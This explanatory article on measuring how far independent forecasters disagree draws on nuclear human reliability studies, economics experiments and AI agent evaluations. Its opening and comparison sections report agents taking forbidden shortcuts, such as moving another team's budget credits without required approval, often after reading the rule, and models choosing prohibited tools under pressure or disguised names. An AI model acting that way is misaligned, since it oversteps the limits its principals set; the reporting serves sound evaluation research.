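# Blind predictions of AI behaviour: how far independent analysts disagree, and how to measure and report it

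## What a blind prediction exercise is and what the spread tells you

In a blind prediction exercise, several teams predict what a person or an AI system will do in a test that nobody has run yet, without seeing each other's answers. The organisers then run the test and measure how close the predictions were to the result and how far apart they were from each other. This spread matters because most decisions rest on one analyst's forecast, and someone who reads only that forecast cannot tell what another competent analyst would have predicted.

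*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) can serve as an example. It gave seven office jobs to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one job, a cloud budget is running short and the agent has to keep the service from slowing down. The agent is allowed to scale services back, ask for an extension and record the decision. It could also move credits out of another team's budget without the approval that the finance rules require. One version of every job blocked the permitted route, so an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. Ten models each did this version of the seven jobs three times, for a total of 210 runs.

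Suppose five teams had read this description beforehand and predicted the share of runs in which an agent would take the forbidden shortcut. One team might have predicted 1%, reasoning that developers train their models to follow rules. Another might have predicted 60%, expecting a model trained to finish tasks to finish them. The other three might have predicted 3%, 10% and 30%. These predictions are hypothetical, but in the actual experiment agents took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs (17.6%), compared with 4 of 210 when the permitted route was open. The spread is how far the teams' predictions of the same quantity differ from each other. Here the highest prediction is 60 times the lowest, a difference of nearly two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A client who had hired only one of the teams would not have known how much the others disagreed.

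### Why the predictions must be blind and on record

A prediction is blind when the people who make it know neither the outcome nor the other teams' predictions. A team that has seen three others write "about 5%" will tend to drift towards 5%. This narrows the spread, and the teams' agreement is then no evidence of what independent analysts would conclude. With AI systems, the outcome is also unusually easy to leak, since a team with access to the model can run the test in private and submit the result as a forecast. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, therefore wants an administrator to keep forecasters from running the test.

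Even when predictions are blind, teams can still argue afterwards about whether they were right. A team that said the agents would "rarely" take the shortcut can claim that a result of 17.6% confirms its prediction, and so can a team that warned of "a real risk". Pre-registration prevents this by having the team record its prediction and the rule for judging it, in a fixed, dated form, before anyone collects the data. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, argue for the practice in science generally. They distinguish prediction from postdiction, which is explaining observations after seeing them, and warn that people easily mistake one for the other. Both safeguards are needed, because a team can register a number after peeking at a pilot run, and a blind team with no record can misremember what it thought.

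Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, points out that the prediction and the plan for analysing the data are separate things to register. Even a simple count needs a plan, though this is easy to overlook. *Instrumental Choices* has three possible counts. Across all 1,680 runs of the study, which include versions of the jobs where the rules permitted the shortcut, the automatic scorer flagged 84 uses of it. The researchers added two after reading transcripts, and a later audit of the resulting 86 found clear support for a task-directed shortcut in 83. These differences are trivial here, but for a behaviour that turns up three times in a thousand runs, differences this large would decide which team was right.

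Recent evidence has weakened the common argument that pre-registration protects people from hindsight bias, the tendency to find a result more predictable once they know it. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 351 presenters of conference posters, which found no relation between having pre-registered a study and how expected its results seemed afterwards. *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* (Rubin) gives the correlation as −.01. But the survey concerns only how results feel to the people who obtained them, and a dated record lets somebody else check a prediction regardless of how the forecaster feels.

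Some evidence suggests that the record matters in practice. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared parapsychology studies from the same years and found statistically significant results in 16% of the pre-registered ones and 46.6% of the others. Researchers chose whether to register, so who registers may explain part of the gap.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The organisers can calculate the spread as soon as the predictions arrive. They can calculate the error, which is how far a prediction lies from the test result, only after the test has been run. A small spread does not mean that the error is small, as two invented exercises with the same outcome show.

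| Three teams' predictions | Their average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3% | 2% | 18% |
| 2%, 12%, 40% | 18% | 18% |

In the top row, the teams agree but are all badly wrong. This is an example of shared error, where most teams miss in the same direction and you can't see it from the spread. It can arise when everyone relies on the same earlier study or overlooks the same feature of the test. In the bottom row, the teams disagree widely and no single team is exactly right, but their average is.

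A short identity connects the two rows. For any set of predictions of the same quantity:

mean of (prediction − outcome)² = (average prediction − outcome)² + mean of (prediction − average prediction)²

The left side is the squared error of a typical team. The right side adds the squared error of the average prediction, which captures the shared error, to the variance of the predictions, which is one measure of spread. In squared percentage points, the right side is 256 + 0.7 for the top row and 0 + 258.7 for the bottom row. The square root of each sum is about 16 points, so a client who picks one team at random can expect an equally large error in either exercise. In the bottom row, though, the client could have seen from the spread in advance that a single team's prediction might be far off.

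A wide spread therefore means that the typical error is large, whatever the outcome, but the error can still be large when the spread is narrow. The identity also holds if you take the logarithm of every percentage. This works better for rare events, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters more than the difference between 30% and 31%.

A team's stated uncertainty about its own prediction is separate from the spread between teams. A team may write "10%, and probably between 5% and 20%". Nuclear analysts often express this uncertainty as an error factor, which the glossary of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines, for a lognormal distribution, as the 95th percentile divided by the median. If a team gives a median of 1% and an error factor of 5, it sees a 5% chance that the true figure exceeds 5%. Teams can each be confident and still disagree widely. If one team predicts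 1% with a ceiling of 5% and another predicts 30% with a floor of 15%, at least one has stated too little uncertainty, and this is clear before any test.

Finally, the behaviour itself varies from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. One cause is that language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a small early difference can change how the rest of a long task goes. Researchers still often run each task only once, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that an apparent improvement from 31% to 33% on a single run may be luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 runs of each set-up on a single task to see the whole distribution of outcomes.

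Organisers measure a forecast's error against the observed rate, which is imprecise because results vary from run to run. This variation does not itself make a forecast wrong, since a prediction of 18% already allows for either result in any given run. But an agent that takes the shortcut in 17.6% of runs will avoid it in three straight runs more than half the time, and a team that predicted 1% would then look excellent. Even 37 violations in 210 runs are compatible with true rates from about 13% to 23%, so the result cannot separate a team that predicted 15% from one that predicted 20%. That range treats the runs as independent draws, which is not quite right because they came from ten different models.

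### Human reliability analysis

The best-documented exercises of this kind come from nuclear safety. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the practice of estimating how likely people are to fail at a task in a hazardous system and identifying why. Its unit of analysis is the human failure event, a precisely defined failure by operators, such as a control-room crew not finding and isolating a ruptured steam generator within 25 minutes. The estimated probability of such an event is its human error probability. Engineers combine these probabilities with those of pumps and valves failing in a model of the whole plant to calculate the chance of an accident such as damage to the reactor core.

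To reach the number, analysts study the scenario and look for performance-shaping factors, conditions that make failure more or less likely, such as time pressure or misleading instruments. They then follow a method, a written procedure that turns the factors into a probability. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, describe one that splits the probability in two:

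P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Here P_t is the chance that the crew needs more time than is available, and P_c is the chance that it has enough time but fails through a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating. With P_t at 2% and P_c at 5%, the human error probability is 6.9%. The formula is exact, but its inputs are less certain. The NRC's staff derived the values behind P_c from data on human error, using interpolation and engineering judgement, and the analyst must still decide which of 20 factors apply and how strongly.

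Regulators use the results of human reliability analysis (HRA) to make decisions such as whether a plant may change its licence conditions. The many available methods differed in scope and in their underlying models, so the NRC's commissioners asked for an evaluation that would lead either to a single method or to guidance on when to use each one. Comparing the methods only with each other could not settle the question, because it would show how far their predictions differed but not the errors they shared. According to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*, earlier benchmarks had put less emphasis on comparison with data. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) therefore had thirteen teams blindly predict how real crews would cope with simulated emergencies.

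### How far the comparison with AI goes

Someone who forecasts an agent's forbidden actions has much the same job as an HRA analyst. Both predict failures that are mostly rare. Agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of all runs by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a figure that includes runs in which the rules allowed it. The details of the scenario can also matter more than any general view of how careful the operator or the model is. In the nuclear study, all 14 crews isolated the ruptured steam generator in the plain version of the accident, but seven failed to do so in time when the radiation readings that normally indicate the leak were missing.

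*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models pick a prohibited tool. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left their functions and the warnings about them unchanged. A team that wasn't told the tools' names could hardly have predicted both figures.

Analysts also use expert judgement to decide how much weight each factor gets. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues found that pressure, such as a deadline or scarce resources, made violations much more common. In *Instrumental Choices*, telling the agents that the task was critical changed the rate by 0.0 percentage points. This is probably because the safe tool in *PropensityBench* always returns an error, so the permitted route has already failed when the agent is under pressure, whereas the agents in *Instrumental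 Choices* could still finish the task honestly. An analyst who used the weight for pressure from one test to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

Unlike nuclear analysts, AI researchers can repeat a test many times. If crews fail at some task 1% of the time, all fourteen crews in a study will succeed in about 87% of such studies, so the count cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one in ten thousand. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by contrast, uses data from 60,000 runs. AI researchers can therefore measure error far more precisely than nuclear analysts can. Predictions are still needed even though laboratories can measure behaviour directly, because people will use the system in situations no laboratory has tried. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) starts from this need to anticipate behaviour on new inputs.

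AI systems also change faster than control rooms do. A crew trained on standard emergency procedures will probably behave next year much as it does now, so experience with crews accumulates. A record of accurate predictions about one model may help little in predicting its successor, because models can behave very differently. Among the ten models in *Instrumental Choices*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut, while Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs. Analysts also can't interview a model with the same confidence as the nuclear researchers who interviewed crews after each scenario, since the reasoning a model writes out is often not a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

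The last difference is what counts as a failure. The NRC's glossary excludes "malevolent behavior" from its definition of human error, and HRA methods assume operators who want to do the right thing. Tests of forbidden actions partly examine whether that assumption holds for a machine. In 69 of the 83 shortcuts that the audit in *Instrumental Choices* supported, the agent had opened the relevant policy, or another document that marked the limit, before it acted. (The 83 include some runs in which the policy permitted the shortcut.) *Instrumental Choices* did not test whether the models had understood what they read, and it found no sign of coherent planning against the user. Still, an agent that opens a rule and then breaks it may fail for quite different reasons from a crew that misreads a gauge, and nuclear analysts chose the factors they catalogued with the crew in mind.

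## The spread found when teams predicted nuclear control-room crews

Nuclear engineers were measuring how far analysts disagree long before the international study. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews the earlier exercises for lessons on how to run such a comparison. In the largest exercise, researchers had only the analysts' predictions to compare, while others also had observed error rates.

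### The European exercise of the 1980s

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the Human Factors Reliability Benchmark Exercise from Ispra, Italy. Fifteen teams from industry, utilities, regulators and research institutions all analysed work on the system that feeds water to the steam generators of a German reactor. One task was routine testing and maintenance, for which staff follow written procedures. The other was an emergency in which the plant loses its outside power supply and operators have 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators drops to a critical level.

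The organisers had the teams analyse the maintenance task three times, leaving them less to decide each time. In the first round, every team received the same documents and a video of the work, and chose its own method. The teams divided the job into such different steps, or focused on such different parts of it, that the organisers could hardly compare the results.

The organisers therefore named two specific failures for the next round: not noticing that a check valve had failed, and leaving vent valves open after the test. They also told every team to use the same two methods. In the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the analyst breaks a task into steps and looks up a failure probability for each step in published tables. In the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), judges rate the performance-shaping factors, and a formula turns the ratings into a probability.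 The predictions were still far apart. For the final round, the organisers fully analysed one failure and left the teams to fill in only the probability. This reduced the spread, but considerable differences remained because analysts who all used THERP looked in different tables or picked different entries from the same table.

According to Boring and colleagues, many of the probabilities differed by several orders of magnitude even without the differences in modelling. Defining the failure for the teams evidently removes part of the spread, but teams still reached different numbers when they used a written method with numerical tables. However, the exercise made teams use SLIM without recording how experienced they were with it, which may have added disagreement. SLIM and THERP results also agreed more closely than they should have, because some teams had used THERP figures to calibrate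 SLIM.

More detailed analyses were not better, and teams that split the tasks very finely tended to overlook the most important errors. The spread was again considerable in the power-loss emergency, where the organisers let the teams model the task as they wished. It was wider with the Human Cognitive Reliability model than with THERP.

Nobody compared these predictions with real operators' performance, so the exercise can't show which of the fifteen teams came closest. It also used only each team's single best estimate. Boring and colleagues point out that some conflicting predictions might have overlapped if the teams had stated their uncertainty.

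### Earlier comparisons with observed errors

Zimolong compared observed behaviour with only a few predictions. In the study, 48 people ran a simulated manufacturing process and had to shut down each machine for servicing before it failed. The job had twelve versions, which differed in whether good work earned money, whether a second, urgent task ran alongside, and how often the machines needed maintenance. The participants' overall error rate was 2.9%. The SLIM prediction was 3.7%, and the THERP prediction was 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on which multiplier the analyst applied.

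Both methods gave accurate overall figures, but the judges who had supplied the SLIM ratings were poor at ranking the twelve versions by difficulty. Their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the observed one, where 1 would be a perfect match. They had expected the second task to matter most, but the money and the maintenance schedule mattered more. THERP could not produce separate predictions for the twelve versions. The accurate overall figures therefore did not show that the judges knew what made the job hard, and they would have been little use to a client who needed a prediction for one particular version.

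The judges had no experience of human reliability analysis, which may explain some of this. The participants could also finish more parts by putting off the servicing, so some of the breakdowns that Zimolong counted as errors may have resulted from risks they took deliberately.

Kirwan's validation is the strongest of the early studies because it had both many analysts and data. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each of three methods, estimated the probability of error in 30 tasks within two days. For all but one of the tasks, a database held an error rate observed in plants or simulators. The methods were THERP, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) and Justification of Human Error Data Information (JHEDI), all widely used in the British nuclear industry. With HEART, an analyst picks the generic task type that fits best and multiplies its basic error probability by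 a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely.

On average, 72% of an analyst's estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate, and every analyst had at least 60% of their estimates in that range. For nearly 77% of the analysts, the estimates also correlated significantly with the recorded rates. Boring and colleagues interpreted these results as a high degree of precision. They are good results for rare events, but a factor of ten is a generous standard. If the true rate is 1%, any prediction between 0.1% and 10% meets it, so two analysts can both meet it and differ by a factor of 100. The analysts also judged their own accuracy poorly, and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

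Kirwan's tasks were mostly ones that people carry out by skill or by following rules, such as maintenance. They did not include situations in which operators have to work out what is going wrong, which matter most in an accident. Maguire later applied HEART to flying and found that its estimates for tasks such as landing and hovering were within a factor of ten of error rates from a US Army database. Maguire had to adjust those rates for errors that crews never reported. Because a single team made the estimates, the study does not show how much teams differ.

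### How the Halden study worked

Fourteen licensed crews, all from one plant, took part in the International HRA Empirical Study. They worked at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, a research programme under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in a simulator that reproduces a whole reactor with three steam generators. Each crew spent three days there and went through two accidents, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, in both an easy and a complex form.

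Thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research bodies produced fourteen analyses with thirteen methods. Each team had two to five members. Before the predictions, the organisers sent every team the same information pack, containing the scenarios, the plant's emergency procedures, a description of the simulator and the background of the crews. Teams could ask questions, and everyone received all the questions and answers. Forester, Dang and colleagues report in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods* that, for every human failure event, each team then had to estimate its probability, identify the factors that would drive the crews' performance, and describe how the crews would respond and where they would run into trouble.

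The crews knew nothing about the scenarios in advance. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing any predictions, and the assessment group, which compared the predictions with that performance, received no results until it had reviewed the teams' submissions. The crews had been in the simulator in 2006 and the teams began predicting only in 2007, so the predictions were blind only because the organisers kept the results secret.

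The blinding was weaker for the feedwater accident. At a workshop in October 2007, before predicting the loss of feedwater, the teams discussed how the crews had performed in part of the tube-rupture scenarios. They hadn't seen the feedwater results, but they knew how these crews tended to work. The team that used ATHEANA, a method for finding circumstances likely to lead a crew into error, adjusted its feedwater analysis to what it had learned. Its numbers had mostly been a poor match for the tube rupture but were a very close match for the loss of feedwater.

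The fourteen analyses were also not fully independent. According to the NRC's list of participants, the same two Czech analysts produced two of them with different methods, and two other people were on both the HEART team and the team that used a variant of THERP. Such overlap is common in a small field, but it means the spread comes from fewer than fourteen separate groups of people.

### What the crews did

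In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water runs through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean side. The crew has to find and isolate the damaged generator, cool the reactor, lower the pressure that drives the leak, and then stop the emergency pumps. In the complex version, a steam line also broke and the radiation readings were missing.

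In a loss of feedwater, the clean water stops arriving and the generators gradually boil dry. The last resort is "bleed and feed", in which the crew opens relief valves to let hot water and steam out of the reactor's cooling circuit and pumps cold water in. The NRC reports these results, with the events of each accident in order of difficulty:

| Event | Version | Crews that failed | Difficulty rating |
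|---|---|---|---|
| **Tube rupture** | | | |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve; indicator shows "closed" | Complex | 7 of 7 | Very difficult |
| Find and isolate the damaged generator | Complex | 7 of 14 | Difficult |
| Lower the reactor pressure | Complex | 2 of 14 | Somewhat difficult |
| Lower the reactor pressure | Easy | 1 of 14 | Somewhat difficult |
| Find and isolate the damaged generator | Easy | 1 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
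| Cool the reactor | Easy | 1 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Cool the reactor | Complex | 0 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve; indicator shows "open" | Complex | 0 of 7 | Easy |
| Stop the emergency pumps | Easy | 0 of 14 | Very easy |
| **Loss of feedwater** | | | |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators are dry | Complex | 7 of 10 | Very difficult |
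| Start it within 25 minutes afterwards | Complex | 0 of 7 | Somewhat difficult to difficult |
| Start it before the generators are dry | Easy | 0 of 10 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Start it within 25 minutes afterwards | Easy | No crew got this far | Not rated |

Because of simulator problems, the staff could analyse only ten feedwater runs. The experimenters and the assessment group agreed on the difficulty ratings before they compared the crews' performance with the predictions. In rating difficulty, they considered near misses and visible struggles as well as failures.

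"Failed" is a strict term here. In the easy tube rupture, for example, all 14 crews isolated the damaged generator, but one counted as a failure because it took longer than the 25-minute limit. The NRC's own summary credits every crew with success. The limit came partly from what trainers expect of a good crew. In a normal plant risk model, the test would more likely have been whether the generator overfilled.

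The two relief-valve events differed in one detail, what the indicator showed. In each event, seven crews had a leaking valve and five minutes to order the closing of a second valve behind it. All seven crews did so in time when the indicator showed that the leaking valve was open, but all seven failed when it wrongly showed "closed". Following the procedure, these crews went straight on to the next steps, and clear signs of the leak appeared only after the five minutes were over. An analyst who considered only how well crews generally handle a stuck valve would have given both events about the same probability. Predicting both correctly required working out what the crews would see on their screens during those five minutes.

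### One event in detail: two false water levels

In the complex loss of feedwater, the count of seven failures in ten leaves out a lot of detail. The NRC calls this event HFE-1B, a label it also uses for finding the damaged generator in the complex tube rupture.

The procedure required crews to start bleed and feed when the pressure in the reactor circuit became too high, or when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. But two of the three level gauges were faulty and would never show less than 12%, so crews would never see the water-level condition met, however empty the generators became. A crew had to notice that two of the readings had stopped falling without explanation, conclude that the gauges were wrong and act before the generators were dry.

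Meanwhile the procedure also required the crews to restore the water supply with a different set of pumps, which meant first lowering the pressure in the steam generators. Lowering the pressure was difficult because the written instructions were inadequate, and it made the generators empty faster. The study used crews of three, without the operator who would normally have shared this work. Crews practised bleed and feed only once every six years, and never with faulty level gauges.

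The ten crews, to which the study gave letters, responded like this:

| Crew | What happened | When bleed and feed started |
|---|---|---|
| G | Realised that the gauges were wrong | At a level of 3% |
| B, C | Caused high pressure and followed the pressure rule | At 18% and 12% |
| M, I | Suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the water supply | 4 and 7 minutes too late |
| N, K, F | Read single values and did not display the trend | 6, 9 and 17 minutes too late |
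| L, J | Displayed the trend but did not react to it | 15 and 24 minutes too late |

Only one of the three successful crews, crew G, succeeded for the intended reason. Its reactor operator worked out the true level and persuaded the supervisor to act. But the crew had extra time only because it had been slow to lower the pressure in the generators. It then waited too long, so the expert who rated the crews gave it 1 out of 5. Crew B had switched on the emergency pumps by hand because it wanted more control. The pressure rose and triggered the other rule, and the expert gave the crew a 4. Crew C triggered the same rule by failing to lower the pressure properly, and got a 2.

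A team could have predicted a 90% failure rate because it expected hardly any crew to see through the false gauges. That team would have understood the scenario very well, but its prediction would still have been 20 points too high. With ten crews, two lucky successes lower the failure rate by 20 points, and the rate alone doesn't show that they were lucky. The study therefore also collected the teams' reasons for their predictions.

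The seven crews that missed the deadline all started bleed and feed within the following 25 minutes, one of them with only a minute left. The task had become easier by then. The levels on the screen were now straight lines at different heights, which looked much more like readings from broken gauges, and the crews no longer had the competing job of restoring the water supply.

Most teams had expected the opposite. HRA analysts usually assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail at the next step, because whatever misled it is still there. The teams applied a standard formula for this, and many of their predicted failure rates for the second chance were too high. One was 31%. The crews' results don't rule out that figure, since seven crews in a row would still succeed about 7% of the time if it were correct. But as a group, the teams gave the late action a higher failure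 probability than the early one in both the easy and complex versions, and the crews' results suggested the reverse.

### How far apart the predictions were

The NRC measured the spread for each event as the range of predictions left after removing the highest and the lowest. For the tube rupture, the range was about two orders of magnitude, so the second-highest prediction was typically a hundred times the second-lowest. For the loss of feedwater, it was one order of magnitude or slightly more. The spread was wide for both easy and difficult events, even though all the teams had the same detailed description and definition of failure.

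There was some reason to leave out the extremes, since three predictions for the tube rupture lay far from all the others and at least one of them rested on an incorrect assumption. But a client who hires only one team cannot drop its prediction as an outlier. A client who picked one of the fourteen analyses at random would have a one in seven chance of getting the highest or lowest prediction for any given event.

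The range between the second-highest and second-lowest of fourteen predictions is also wider than the likely disagreement between two particular teams. If the logarithms of the predictions roughly follow a normal distribution, the median difference between two randomly chosen teams is a factor of about 6 when the range is two orders of magnitude, and about 2.5 when it is one. These figures are only conversions of the published ranges, but they are closer to the disagreement someone would find by asking for a second opinion.

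The study can't show whether the spread was smaller in the feedwater predictions because the teams had learned from the workshop or because the methods happen to differ less on that accident. The ATHEANA team clearly had learned from it, and one of the teams using ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, may have too, since its analysis also improved. But other teams did worse on the feedwater accident than on the tube rupture. The comparison also included only four feedwater events, all concerning the same action.

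None of the methods was consistently high or low. The same method could produce one of the highest predictions for one event and one of the lowest for another, so multiplying its results by a fixed factor would not have corrected them. The finding also affects regulators, who sometimes use a simple method for a first screening because they expect its results to be on the safe side. ASEP's developer made this claim about ASEP, but both teams that used it greatly underestimated some of the hardest events.

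How much a spread this large matters depends on how the estimate is used. In a plant's risk model, a hundredfold difference in one human error probability changes the estimated frequency of the accidents that depend on it by the same factor, but the total risk may hardly change if other accidents dominate it. The Halden comparison covered only individual events. Kancev and Hausherr (2025), who work at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, compare HRA methods by what they contribute to the risk in a realistic plant model in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*.

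### Where the predictions went wrong

The clearest errors were on the hardest events. Many teams gave failure probabilities that were too low for the relief valve with the false "closed" signal, for finding the damaged generator without radiation readings, and for the feedwater event with the false gauges. Most teams still predicted a failure rate above 10% for the feedwater event, so they expected it to be difficult.

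Some predictions were far too low. One ASEP team predicted a 2.5% chance of failure for the relief valve event, in which all seven crews failed. If that had been the true rate, the chance of all seven failing would have been about six in a trillion. The same team also predicted a 2.5% chance of failing to lower the reactor pressure in the complex version, where two of 14 crews failed. The other ASEP team predicted a 2% chance of failing to find the damaged generator in the complex version, where half of the crews failed.

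These errors had a common cause, which makes them an example of shared error. The crews had to keep interpreting what they saw while they followed the procedure, but several methods allow the analyst to assume that a crew that has opened the right procedure has understood the situation and can fail only in carrying out the steps. Forester and colleagues conclude that leaving out this continued interpretation led in many cases to predicted failure probabilities that were too low. In SPAR-H, a method that the NRC uses, the starting probability of failure is ten times lower for carrying out an action than for diagnosing a problem, so an analyst who decides that no diagnosis is needed lowers the prediction by an order of magnitude before considering anything else about the scenario.

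Other teams correctly identified many of the conditions that would trouble the crews but still gave a low probability of failure. Methods that ask analysts to describe how a crew might fail, such as ATHEANA and the French utility EDF's MERMOS, tended to yield richer and often accurate accounts of what happened in the simulator. But according to Forester and colleagues, these accounts did not necessarily lead to more accurate probabilities. A convincing account therefore does not show that the probability given with it is right.

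Many teams also put the events in the wrong order, which matters because plant engineers often use the probabilities mainly to decide which failure deserves attention first. Taken together, the predicted failure probabilities for the tube rupture fell correctly from the most difficult event to the fourth most difficult. They showed no clear order for the five easier events, though the experimenters could not rank three of those five either. Individual teams often did worse than the group. Some teams' highest and lowest probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten, while the observed failure rates ran from 0 to 100%.

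The structure of a method can contribute to this. In PANAME, which the French nuclear safety institute IRSN applied, the analyst judges the conditions and multiplies the basic probability of an error in carrying out an action by a third, one or three. That probability can therefore differ by at most a factor of nine between the best and worst conditions.

The NRC concluded that HRA can predict how crews perform but needs important improvements. The evidence supports this more strongly for the teams as a group than for any single team. As a group, they recognised that the complex versions would cause more trouble, and their numbers were compatible with the results for most of the events. That compatibility is weak evidence, however, because so many other numbers would also have been compatible.

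### The limits of the study

The study's most serious limitation is its small number of crews. The NRC calculated that no failures among 14 crews is consistent with any true failure rate from about one in ten thousand to 13%. Nearly all the predictions for the easier events fall within a range that wide, including predictions that contradict each other. Three events account for 21 of the study's 26 failures, and they provide nearly all the evidence on the size of the prediction errors.

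The teams also worked under unusual conditions. HRA analysts normally visit the plant, watch crews in training and talk to their trainers. The organisers replaced all this with the information pack, for practical reasons and to give every team the same information. ATHEANA teams usually include operations experts from the plant, but the one in this study had none. The team from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute may have misjudged the crews because Korean crews work differently. Teams that know a plant well might agree more closely than these did.

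On the other hand, the organisers had removed a large source of disagreement by defining every failure for the teams. In ordinary practice analysts often have to decide which failures to consider, and the first round of the European exercise showed how much their results can then differ. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the Halden spread could be wider or narrower than the spread in everyday HRA.

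Conditions in the simulator also differed from those in a plant. Each crew was missing an operator, which added to the workload in the feedwater accident, so a normal crew might have failed less often. The crews also worked on screens instead of the panels they were used to, though they had trained on the screens beforehand. A simulated emergency may not cause the stress of a real one. For these reasons, the failure rates in the table should not be used as estimates for a real plant. The differences don't excuse the low predictions, however, because the teams were asked about these crews in this simulator.

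Finally, only one team used each method, except for SPAR-H, which two teams used. When two predictions differed, the study could not establish whether the methods or the people were responsible. The organisers could sometimes see from a team's documents that it had departed from its method, but this was a judgement rather than a measurement. For this reason, a later study in the United States gave the same method to more than one team (Liao, Forester and colleagues, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*). The detailed results for each method are in Bye, Lois and colleagues (2011), *International HRA Empirical Study*, for the tube rupture, and in a companion volume by Dang, Forester and colleagues (2014) for the loss of feedwater.

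## The spread found when scientists forecast experiments or analyse the same data

The Halden study had fourteen crews and, for almost every method, a single team of analysts. Social scientists can test thousands of people and recruit hundreds of forecasters, so they can measure the outcome and the spread of forecasts far more precisely. Their forecasters usually predict less extreme quantities, such as the average effort of a large group rather than the probability of a rare failure.

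Two kinds of study provide evidence of how much experts disagree. In forecasting studies, people predict a result they have not seen. In many-analyst studies, teams analyse the same finished dataset and report what they find, so they make no blind predictions.

### Experts predicting how hard people will work

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid 9,861 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, with one point for each pair of presses. The task had 18 versions, which differed in one paragraph of the instructions. Some versions offered a bonus for points, two promised money to the Red Cross, and one only asked people to try as hard as they could. A group of 208 academic experts, mostly economists and psychologists, learned the average scores for three versions and predicted the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope had already run the experiment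 but did not look at the full results until they had received the forecasts.

The spread can be calculated from the published squared errors, using the identity in the first section. A typical expert's squared error was 49,822 and that of the average forecast was 12,606, so the variance between experts was 37,216, a standard deviation of 193 points. The real scores for the fifteen versions ran from 1,602 to 2,188, with a standard deviation of 161, so the experts' forecasts for a single version varied more than the real scores did across versions.

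The experts entered their forecasts on a scale from 1,000 to 2,500, so no two could differ by more than a factor of 2.5. Knowing three of the results also gave them a common starting point. Their standard deviation of 193 points, or 10% of the average score, is therefore hard to compare with the hundredfold ranges in the nuclear study.

DellaVigna and Pope gave the same survey to students and online workers. The spread in this table comes from the same calculation, and the rank correlation measures how well people ordered the fifteen versions, where 1 is a perfect order:

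| Forecasters | Number | Spread (standard deviation) | Average individual error | Error of the group's average | Rank correlation, individual | Rank correlation, group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 208 | 193 | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 147 | 197 | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 225 | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 160 | 238 | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
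| Online workers | 762 | 324 | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. For the version that gave the Red Cross one cent per 100 points, the average forecast was 13 points off, while individual experts missed by 164 points on average, some too high and others too low. Averaging helped less when most experts erred in the same direction. Experts expected workers paid one cent per 1,000 points to score 136 points more than unpaid workers, but they scored 362 more.

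A typical expert was less accurate than a constant forecast would have been. Entering 1,908, the average of the three known results, for all fifteen versions would have given an average error of 129 points, compared with 169 for the typical expert. Entering the median of the three would have given 154. A constant forecast can't show which version works best, and the typical expert had some ability to do that, but the comparison shows that much of what an expert added to the known results was noise. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports the same pattern more widely. Behavioural scientists were consistently no better than simple rules, and often worse. They also overestimated how well behavioural interventions work.

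Expertise made little difference among the academics. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and neither citations nor having published on the topic of a particular version improved the forecasts. The experts had predicted that their most cited colleagues would do better. Academics were no better than the online workers at ranking the versions, but they predicted the size of the scores more accurately, mainly because many workers guessed too low throughout.

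A short track record was a better guide to accuracy than credentials. DellaVigna and Pope selected the most promising fifth of the students, largely by how small their error was on one easy question about a four-cent bonus. On the remaining questions, these students missed by 148 points, compared with 175 for the experts.

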